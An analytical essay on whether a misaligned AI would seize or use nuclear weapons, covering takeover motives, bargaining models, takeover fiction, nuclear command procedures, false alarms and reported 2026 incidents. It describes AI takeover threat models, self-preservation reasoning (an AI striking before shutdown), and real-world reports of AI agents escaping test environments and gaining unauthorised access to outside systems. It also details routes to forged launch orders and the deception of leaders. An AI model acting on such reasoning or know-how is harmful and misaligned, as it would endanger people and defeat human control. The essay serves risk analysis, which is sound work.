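In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives two main reasons why an AI's goals might conflict with people's. First, engineers don't write an AI's goals directly but train it with rewards, which may be poor stand-ins for what they want. Second, power, autonomy and resources help with almost any goal, and an AI that seeks them will come into conflict with the people who have them. These reasons make a conflict of interest plausible, but companies, unions and neighbouring states often have conflicting interests and rarely go to war. Whether an AI would go to war, and whether it would use nuclear weapons, depends on what it would gain and lose.

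### Four uses

An AI might want to kill everyone because, according to 80,000 Hours, extinction would completely remove any threat humans pose to its power. RAND's study found that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to this. An AI that had already taken over would also gain little by killing everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably reduce the resources such an AI could eventually obtain by less than a billionth, mainly by delaying its industrial expansion by perhaps a month. The essay still puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent if misaligned AIs take over. Most of that comes from industry making the Earth uninhabitable after the takeover. Killing to take or keep power accounts for only about 5 per cent, and nuclear weapons would matter mostly in that scenario. These figures are rough guesses from what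 the author calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

A more limited aim would be to cripple the states that could resist, which would require destroying only governments, armed forces and perhaps the data centres of rival AIs. Nuclear weapons suit this aim better because most of these targets are few in number and stay in one place. Missile submarines are an exception because they move, and their crews could fire back at whatever territory the AI depended on. Redwood Research argues that a weaker AI has more reason to kill large numbers of people, since it would have more trouble securing power otherwise. But killing fewer people might help it keep human allies while it still needed them.

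Nuclear blackmail leaves factories intact, but to make a demand, the AI has to reveal that it exists and roughly what it controls, so governments learn which systems to disconnect. The threat is also less believable if carrying it out would destroy the AI's own electricity supply.

Finally, the AI could provoke humans into fighting each other, which requires no control of any warhead and can hide who is responsible. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a fictional scenario by Clymer, describes an AI called U3 that does this. U3 plants evidence that persuades the CIA that China will invade Taiwan, and persuades China's leaders that the United States will attack its AI supply chains. It then imitates a commander's voice, supplies valid authentication codes and orders an American ship to strike a Chinese base. The two countries use up most of their long-range conventional missiles within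 two weeks. U3 aims for a nuclear war, but officials grow suspicious about how the fighting started, and the war never goes nuclear.

Provocation is an unreliable strategy because the AI cannot control how far the war goes. The war may be too limited to serve the AI's purpose, as happens to U3, or so destructive that the AI loses its own data centres. Provocation also depends on nobody finding out who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If officials can do that quickly, the states might unite against the AI instead of fighting each other.

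### What the AI would lose

The main objection to the idea that a misaligned AI would have reason to use nuclear weapons is that a nuclear war would wreck the infrastructure the AI runs on. A large AI system needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that need constant cooling and use as much electricity as a town. Unlike people, who can survive for a while without electricity, an AI can't run without it at all. It also depends on workers to fuel the power stations, repair the transmission lines and replace broken parts. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan, and those factories need very pure chemicals, precision optics and machine tools from suppliers in many countries. A general nuclear war would destroy some of these sites, kill or displace the people who run others, and stop the trade that connects them.

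A warhead that explodes at high altitude also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could use such pulses against an AI that had spread around the world. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components. Long cables would pick up far more energy.

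The pulse is weaker than this suggests over most of the area it reaches. Each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks we probably can't know how much a pulse would damage electronics without setting one off, but that it might severely affect electricity networks. An AI could therefore still have most of its chips intact after the war, but only enough generator fuel to run them for a few days.

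### Backups, robots and acceptable losses

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, considers whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In the comments, one reader argued that an AI could accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could restore the rest from backups. No government that cares about its citizens would accept such losses. The essay's author agreed that an agent able to rebuild itself, and concerned mainly with the distant future, would attack with a smaller advantage than a democracy would need.

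The argument's weak point is its condition that the enemy loses everything. Even the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would leave survivors, some of them in countries with undamaged power stations and armies. They would have strong reason to hunt for the AI's surviving 1 per cent. A backup also could not run until someone or something supplied it with chips and electricity.

After a nuclear war, robots could maintain and expand an AI's hardware without people. Suppose everyone died except one AI of human-level ability, running on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the robots could scavenge more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, add copies of the AI and eventually build a simple chip factory. This seems physically possible, though slow. But it assumes that the AI can run on very little hardware, that the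 robots can repair each other, and that no people are left to interfere. If the AI needed a whole data centre to think well, it would be least capable just after the war, when survivors had most reason to attack it.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far machines have replaced people in the economy. While people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, a large nuclear war would probably be suicidal for an AI. It would have a reason to start one only if it did not care about surviving or expected people to delete it anyway. Once robots could run a small, remote industrial base without help, the war would harm the AI less than it harmed people. If people could still shut the AI down at that point, nuclear weapons would be most useful to it. Further automation would reduce the incentive again, because an AI that ran most of the world's industry would own most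 of the targets and face little resistance. The risk would peak in the middle of this process, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that automation could also make human leaders more willing to take chances in a confrontation, because a government has less practical need to protect its civilians once robots do the work and the leaders themselves are safe.

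### How many deaths control would take

Existential Risk Observatory's main reply to RAND was that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in May 1940 and killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the population. The Observatory concludes that to take control, an AI would only need to show enough strength and disable enough of its opponents' ability to resist. It could also use propaganda or hire people with stolen money. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. A few warheads on large cities could kill that many, so if the analogy holds, the limits on what nuclear weapons can do, which reassured RAND, hardly matter.

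The number of deaths explains only part of the Dutch surrender. German ground forces had invaded four days earlier and were already in Rotterdam, and German commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch army was losing, and an occupying administration was ready to take over. The Blitz killed about 43,000 people in Britain, roughly 0.09 per cent of the population and seven times the Dutch share. But Britain kept fighting, because no German army had landed. An AI that bombed a city without robots or human collaborators to occupy it would be in a position more like Germany's when it bombed London than when it bombed Rotterdam.

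The Dutch government escaped to London, and Allied armies ended the German occupation five years later, so the loss of control was not permanent. If an AI subdued every state at once, no allies would remain to free them, but this is much harder than defeating one small neighbour. Taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, but the bombing of Rotterdam does not show that an attack of that size is enough without an occupying force.

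Whether people surrender also depends on what they expect to happen afterward. The Dutch could reasonably expect most of them to survive under German rule, though the occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. People who believed an AI would kill them all even if they surrendered would have no reason to do so.

### Why most conflicts end in a deal

Goldstein approaches the same problem through the bargaining model of war, which he takes from Fearon and other political scientists. An AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*, but the war destroys a fraction *d*. The AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) and humanity (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful division always leaves an extra *d* to share. With even odds and a war that destroys 20 per cent, each side expects 0.4 from fighting,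 and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 leaves both better off.

Because nuclear war is so destructive, it makes a deal more attractive. If war destroyed 90 per cent of what the two sides wanted, and each had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 0.05 of the original value from fighting. An AI indifferent to casualties might regard only 5 per cent as lost and refuse any deal worth less than 0.475, while people would still settle for as little as 0.05. Many deals would still be acceptable to both sides, but the AI could demand much more. In this model, indifference to losses therefore gives the AI more reason to threaten nuclear war than to start one.

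Wars still happen, and Goldstein thinks the usual causes would be especially strong between people and AI. One cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, the AI puts its chance of victory at 70 per cent, and people put the AI's chance at 40 per cent. The AI would then want at least 56 per cent of the total and people would want at least 48 per cent, so no division could satisfy both. Such disagreement is likely because nobody has fought such a war, test scores do not translate into military strength, and both sides have reasons to bluff. People may also assume that an AI will always be obedient.

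An AI that controlled a missile force might struggle to prove it, because revealing how it got in would let engineers shut it out. A government might then wrongly assume that the AI was bluffing and refuse its demands. But if both sides expected a war to destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, each would expect to gain less than half of the original value by fighting, even if it was certain of winning. A settlement could therefore give both sides more than they expected from war. This makes overconfidence more likely to start a limited war that later escalates than a deliberate nuclear war.

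The other reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep its promises, especially while the AI is growing stronger. Suppose the two sides are competing for a prize worth 1 each year, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of it. People would win a war this year with a probability of 90 per cent, but next year the AI would have that advantage. If people fight now, and the winner keeps the prize for both years, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. Under peace they could get at most 1 this year and 0.28 next year, when the AI could insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of 1.28. They do better by attacking now, even though both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to be generous later.

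In this example, humanity has the motive to attack first. The AI would prefer to wait, unless it sees the attack coming and strikes before it. By contrast, an AI whose engineers plan to retrain or replace it is the one losing power, so it might act early with whatever it could reach. Some compromises make the problem worse. Goldstein notes that agreeing to an off switch weakens an AI and leaves it with no protection if people break their side of the deal.

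Once fighting starts, both sides may want to keep it limited but fail to agree on where to stop. In Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. States have settled on obvious limits, such as borders, the protection of civilians and the avoidance of nuclear weapons, partly because each has something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians to lose. Goldstein suggests that an AI might not even see nuclear weapons as a special class of weapon, although the damage they would do to electricity networks gives most AIs a practical reason to treat them differently.

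Goldstein limits the model to AIs with roughly human-level power. An AI as far ahead of humanity as people are of ants would have little reason to bargain, because humans could do little to harm it, but it would also have little need for nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons against the alternatives

An AI that decides to use force still has to choose the means. Nuclear weapons are much the fastest of these but among the worst for the AI itself:

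| Means | Access | Speed | Secrecy | Damage to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Guarded by nine states | Under an hour once launched | None after launch, though the culprit may stay hidden | Heavy losses of power, factories and workers |
| Engineered pathogens | Laboratories and hired or deceived staff | Weeks to months after release | High until people fall ill | Machines survive, but workers die |
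| Armed robots and drones | Large factories | Years to build | Low, unless governments order them | Slight |
| Money, persuasion and politics | Available to any capable AI | Months to years | High, since much of it is legal | Almost none |

Pathogens would also threaten the infrastructure an AI needs, because power stations fail when their operators die. Their advantage over nuclear weapons is that the machines remain usable and the AI can choose whom to protect, for example by vaccinating the workers it needs. But pathogens may be less reliable than many writers assume. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that extinction by engineered disease is far from certain, especially if defenders also have powerful AI.

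A misaligned AI would have the most reason to use nuclear weapons if it already had access to them and had very little time. If engineers were about to shut it down, it could not wait months for a pathogen to spread. With more time, most alternatives would leave it better off. It might then see nuclear weapons more as a threat, since governments could use them against its data centres, and try to disable the weapons instead.

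### What the takeover stories choose

The best-known detailed takeover stories mostly avoid nuclear weapons. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month forecast written as fiction, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese rival deceive both governments. Agent-5 could attempt a coup early on, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through politics instead. It persuades American commanders to give it a larger role by warning that China is preparing new weapons and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, so the fear of nuclear war helps it gain power without any launch.

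Both countries then build robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The two AIs avoid fighting each other by designing a joint successor that serves both of their goals, while people believe it is a peace treaty. Neither AI has to trust the other's promises, because each side can check that the successor is replacing the old systems. In 2030 the successor releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. This attack comes more than two years after the end of 2027, when the scenario places humans' last plausible chance to control their future.

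In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI called Sable wants to weaken human control because it cannot reach some military AI laboratories. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable chooses a virus that causes cancer about a month after a mild infection, since it still depends on human technology and workers. Sable also designs the treatments, so it can decide who lives. About 10 per cent of people die within six months, and robots begin to replace them. Extinction comes later, after Sable becomes far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares's note on the technologies in that ending, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, lists a toxin that tiny drones could deliver, molecular machines and the boiling of the oceans, but no nuclear weapons.

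Clymer gives nuclear weapons the largest role. U3 builds a self-replicating biological weapon because it can do so secretly, in laboratories whose staff think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Because the weapon would not reach submarine crews or pilots in shelters, U3 first tries to make the great powers destroy each other's forces. It also prepares hidden industrial bases and vaccinates the people who will work in them. When it later offers vaccines in return for surrender, Russia accepts, while China and the United States ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities to try to stop U3. This is the only nuclear attack in the story, and it fails.

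These stories are weak evidence about what a real AI would do. Their authors belong to a small community and know each other's arguments, and Yudkowsky and Soares state in *Resources for Part II* that their scenario is not a prediction. Still, they were all looking for a way an AI could win, and they chose biology because it can be used secretly and leaves machines undamaged, which are reasons that follow from the AI's dependence on industry. In the stories, the AIs also have months or years to prepare, and none of them already has access to missiles and expects people to shut it down within hours.

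## Launching nuclear weapons without authority

An AI with a reason to use nuclear weapons would still have to gain control of some. A president's rash order is not an unauthorised launch, because the president is entitled to give it.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes two conflicting aims in nuclear command. A government wants to be sure that nobody can fire its weapons by accident or without permission, but also that they will fire if its leader gives the order, even during a surprise attack. Any check that might stop an intruder might also delay a genuine order, which limits how many checks a government will accept.

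### How an American order reaches the missiles

The American launch procedure is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes it from first warning to launch, based partly on interviews with retired officials.

The process usually starts with a warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars can pick up the missile about ten minutes into its flight. Analysts compare the two because the sensors rely on different physics and are unlikely to produce the same error. To fake an attack, an outsider would have to fool both kinds of sensor and the analysts. But the president can order a nuclear strike without any warning, so someone forging an order could skip this stage.

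The US president alone decides whether to launch the country's nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the order does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule it. If missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Because the barrier is a person, an intruder would have to impersonate or bypass the president.

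Next, the president has to prove his identity, using a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The card is often called "the nuclear codes", but it cannot launch anything. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later found it in a bin. A thief with the card would also need secure communications equipment, but the main obstacle would be convincing officers who expect to hear from the president's advisers as well. Without a crisis under way, those officers would have time to ask questions. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons.

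The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it within a minute of the president's order, and crews would receive it seconds later. The barrier at this stage is mainly digital, because a forger would need valid codes and access to the military channels that carry the message.

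Crews compare the codes in a launch order with those on a sealed card kept in a locked safe. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people and about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. The two officers in a crew cast a vote by turning their keys together. Two votes are enough to launch the squadron's missiles, so four officers could carry out an order that the other six refused.

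Safes and keys provide a physical barrier to an unauthorised launch, but the officers in an underground bunker are a weaker human barrier than those at the command centre. They do not know why someone has ordered a launch, and they assume that an order with valid codes is lawful, so they would struggle to recognise a forgery that passed their checks.

The last stage is releasing the weapon. An attacker who bypassed the crews and went to a silo would face guards, concrete and the locks on the weapon. If the crews accept an order, land-based missiles can leave their silos in as little as two minutes, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight. Officials who noticed a false order would have very little time to stop it.

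### Russia, China and the United Kingdom

Other nuclear states publish much less, and the details for Russia and China come largely from former officers, foreign governments and outside researchers.

| Country | Who can order a launch | Main obstacle to an intruder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Codes that the crews do not hold until an order arrives | Land-based missiles are ready within minutes |
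| Russia | The president, though the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have similar terminals | Codes and central control by the General Staff | Many missiles on high alert, and a partly automatic backup |
| China | The Communist Party's top leaders, through the Central Military Commission | Many warheads are reportedly kept apart from their missiles | More missiles now appear to be ready for launch |
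| United Kingdom | The prime minister | The submarine on patrol is hidden, and normally days from being ready to fire | The crew can fire without a code from outside |

Storing warheads apart from their missiles is perhaps the strongest protection against hacking. No message can launch a warhead that isn't on a missile, and soldiers would need hours or days to fit it. China is giving up some of this protection as it fills new silos with missiles and improves its early warning, because missiles meant to launch before an attack lands must already have their warheads fitted.

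Britain relies almost entirely on people to prevent an unauthorized launch. Its submarines carry no lock that needs a code from London, so a crew that agreed to fire could do so. An outsider would have to deceive or recruit several members of a crew that spends months underwater with very little outside contact. Each submarine also carries a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate. The commander opens it only after judging that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

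Russia's Perimeter system, described above under delegation, might leave an intruder with fewer people to get past, but reportedly only after Russia had switched it on in a crisis.

### Why seizure looks implausible

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear weapons "are not networked" and that nobody can hack them directly. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. Goldstein and Salib make a possible exception for the systems that transmit launch orders. This exception is large, because an intruder who could send a convincing order would not need access to the weapon itself. They also warn against assuming that an AI could do anything, however difficult.

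Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the obstacles to hacking nuclear command systems in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. American nuclear command consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. States build in backups that use different frequencies and software, and some parts may use no digital technology. These networks are probably among the best protected that any government has, and governments will use AI to defend them too. An intruder would also need to remain inside for a long time, giving defenders more chances to detect it.

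Winter-Levy's best point is that an attacker couldn't rehearse. Criminals who break into banks can learn from failed attempts, but someone attacking nuclear command can't test malicious software on the real network, because a test could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model, which would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. An AI might build a better model than a human team could, but it would still lack the secret information. A failed attempt could also lead its developers to shut it down.

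Lalwani and Winter-Levy were discussing a state that wants to stop a rival from retaliating, and not all of their argument applies to an unauthorised launch. Backups make an arsenal hard to disable because an attacker has to defeat all of them, but they offer less protection against a false order because a forger needs only one working channel. For example, American command aircraft can launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground are disabled. This makes retaliation more certain but also adds equipment that has to be protected.

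Much therefore depends on whether the barriers can fail together. As a made-up example, suppose an intruder has to get past five barriers and has a one in five chance at each. If the barriers are independent, the chance of success is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. If a single stolen secret defeated four of the barriers at once, the chance would rise to 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 25. The number of checks says little about safety unless engineers also know what the checks have in common.

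Knight-Boyle considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely because of the locks, the identity codes and the rule that several people must turn keys at the same time. She is much less confident in the protection against a president who acts on a mistake, since it depends on a few senior officers asking the right questions.

### How the barriers could weaken

Knight-Boyle writes that older American command systems were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they had no internet connection, and that the risk will grow as the military replaces them. Some of the new software will include AI. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says that AI has to be throughout the command system and could greatly improve early warning, but that the president must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if governments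 respect that limit, engineers will have more code to check, and outside companies will have written some of it.

Auditors have found basic gaps in the digital security of American nuclear warheads and the sites that make them. The National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the warheads. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that in May 2023 the administration had no inventory of the information technology inside its weapons and had not yet officially defined what counts as such technology. It also lacked realistic models of how an attacker might threaten the weapons. Its laboratories and factories may have hundreds of thousands of digital systems that control equipment and buildings, and only one site, in Nevada, had finished assessing those that supported its most important work.

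An earlier GAO audit, in September 2022, made nine recommendations, including closer monitoring of subcontractors' cybersecurity. The agency accepted all nine but had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023.

These findings are worrying but do not show that anyone could launch a missile. The auditors examined warheads and the places that make them, whereas launch orders travel through military networks. A corrupted part in a warhead would be more likely to stop it from working than to launch the missile. The agency has detailed records of every component and told GAO that its older weapons contain little information technology. The concern is greater for the new designs due to enter service after 2030, which may contain more. The audit is more than three years old, so the agency may have closed some of the gaps.

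Communications can also fail without an attacker. In October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. Investigators blamed a badly fitted circuit card and found no sign of sabotage. The failure made a launch from the ground harder, though officials said the missiles could still have been launched from the air. The squadron had five control centres so that it could survive the loss of any one of them, but they shared a network, so one small component could disrupt the whole squadron.

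An adversary may find it easier to target nuclear personnel than equipment. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Several worried that an adversary could use commercial data to identify the people who run an arsenal, then deceive, blackmail or distract many of them at once. The report contrasts today's missile crews with one author's father, a military meteorologist posted to Montana in 1969. He rarely carried ten dollars and ordered from a catalogue once a year, so foreign spies could have learned little about him from a distance. Today's crews carry smartphones, and data brokers may sell information about where they go and what they do.

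Armed forces screen nuclear personnel for debts, poor judgement and divided loyalties. Shaw and colleagues argue that this screening treats a person's weaknesses as fixed, whereas an AI could study someone for months and create new ones, such as by inventing a friend or encouraging a gambling habit. This seems to be a real gap in the screening, though their report collects expert opinion and cites no case of anyone recruiting a missile officer this way.

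Recruiting insiders is also a limited way to launch weapons. For American land-based missiles, an intruder would need at least four officers, in two separate crews, to act at the same moment, and they would still lack the codes that arrive with a real order. Any of the four might report being approached. Insiders would be more useful for providing information or access, or for sabotaging equipment.

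### What AI systems did in 2026

Two developments in 2026 showed that AI had become much better at the digital part of this problem. No published evidence links either development to nuclear systems.

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the break-in inadvertent and reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises other press coverage, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment to carry out the attack. Separately that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European regulators could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December.

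OpenAI has also said that its Astra model reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company initially limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

These incidents weaken a common objection to takeover scenarios, that an AI would not leave its test environment or attack anyone unless a person told it to. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could launch missiles, because Hugging Face runs a public website, whereas a launch control centre has armed guards and no public connection. Hugging Face is more like the ordinary office networks of companies that write software or make parts for the military. An agent that entered one of those networks would still be far from able to send a launch order.

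The second development concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and shows who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. But three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

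An attacker who could break the right cryptographic algorithm might read secret messages or forge a sender's identity. Whether this would help with a launch order depends on details that governments keep secret. Much of the internet's security relies on algorithms that let computers agree on a secret key without prior contact. Missile crews do not need these algorithms, because couriers can bring them sealed codes in advance. A forger would still need the code printed on a card inside a locked safe, which no mathematical discovery would reveal. Broken algorithms could matter more for the networks around the launch system, such as those that carry maintenance records, software updates or orders for spare parts.

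Some forms of encryption also depend on a secret that both sides already share. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of this type. The attack worked only on a deliberately weakened version and did not affect any system in use. Still, it shows that AI research on cryptography extends beyond the kind that sealed codes avoid.

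### One missile, many missiles or none

The difficulty of an unauthorised launch depends on how many weapons the intruder needs. An AI that controlled only a few would have to rely on escalation. So would one that controlled a whole American squadron, which normally has about 50 warheads, roughly 2 per cent of those on high alert worldwide.

An AI that relied on recruited officers to launch many missiles would need new accomplices for each additional squadron, and every approach would increase the risk of discovery. A forged order could launch far more weapons, because the command centre can send the same kind of message to silos, submarines and bombers. The largest danger is therefore that an intruder obtains the secrets that prove an order is genuine. Without them, an intruder who breaks into other parts of the system may be able to cause confusion or damage, but not a mass launch.

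Disabling a weapon is in one respect easier than launching it, because a launch needs every step to work, while a single broken part can stop a missile from leaving its silo. But disabling an entire arsenal is much harder, because the attacker has to defeat all the backups at about the same time, including submarines at sea. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack might delay a state's response, which would help only an attacker who could destroy the state's weapons by other means.

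Cutting communications could also backfire. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system are meant to keep retaliation possible when the country's leaders can't be reached. An AI that tried to protect its data centres by isolating nuclear forces from their governments might leave the decision to launch to a submarine commander who could no longer ask London what had happened.

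## False warnings and the deception of leaders

A president can give a genuine launch order because of a false report. He proves his identity, the codes match and the crews turn their keys. Safeguards against unauthorized launch don't stop the order, because he is entitled to give it. An attacker who deceives leaders this way needs none of the secrets that protect the weapons. The attacker only has to control what a few people see and hear, perhaps for less than half an hour, and some of that information reaches them through ordinary telephones, news channels and aides.

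For a false warning to lead to nuclear war in this scenario, leaders must believe it and order a large strike before any warhead lands, and the country they attack must fire back. Even then, RAND's team found no plausible way for the war to cause extinction.

### How early warning works

A ballistic missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the heat. The warheads then coast through space until they come within range of radars on the ground. The United States looks for agreement between the satellites and the radars. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives "dual phenomenology" as the official name for relying on two independent sources that use different physical principles. Glare can cause a false warning from an infrared camera, and the moon can cause one from a radar, as it did in Greenland in 1960, but the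 same thing rarely causes false warnings from both.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the missile-warning rules issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Operators first pick out a possible launch from background noise such as the aurora. They then work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and tell the command centres. Strategic Command can adjust how often false reports occur, but it concedes in the instruction that their potential "can never be eliminated".

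Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad in return for faster warning, but they want near certainty about an attack on the United States. The two warning systems share satellites and ground stations, however, and Hayes points out that a fault or a cyberattack in the shared equipment could affect both.

All this checking takes time. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack and get American missiles out of their silos, and finds that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide, which is too short to investigate a fraud. But this deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the warheads land. A leader who is prepared to wait will find out within half an hour whether they were real, because a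 deceiver can't fake the destruction of a city for long.

### The main false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explains to President Jimmy Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that this data did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars were working normally and showed none, and the satellites had detected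 no launches. Officers declared the attack false in less than six minutes, although fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false warning came from test software whose output somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers had instead blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake.

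The archive also quotes an account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, of a call that woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. An aide told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski intended to ring Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates had the story second-hand from Brzezinski. If it is right, Brzezinski had already accepted the attack as real, and only the data from the other systems stopped him from reporting it to the president.

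The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructs the next American failure minute by minute. To test its lines to other command centres, NORAD's computers constantly sent a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing zeros with twos. At about 2.25 a.m. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first signal, the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

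NORAD reported almost at once that its sensors had detected nothing. Even so, the Pentagon's command centre called an emergency conference and then raised it to a higher level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted more than half an hour. The error came back three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. On both days, officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack.

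The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a computer processing data from new warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. He also did not yet trust the satellites, and the visual feed showed no launch. Ground radar would have picked up any missiles some minutes later, and according to Physics Today it showed nothing unusual. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

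Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, credits Petrov with saving the world from an accidental nuclear escalation. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, through several centres that could each have judged it false. More importantly, Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. On a warning alone, leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted but does not fire anything.

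Podvig's version is more convincing because it considers how the alarm was handled beyond Petrov's post. It is less reassuring about the present, because since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects this statement may be partly meant to keep attackers uncertain.

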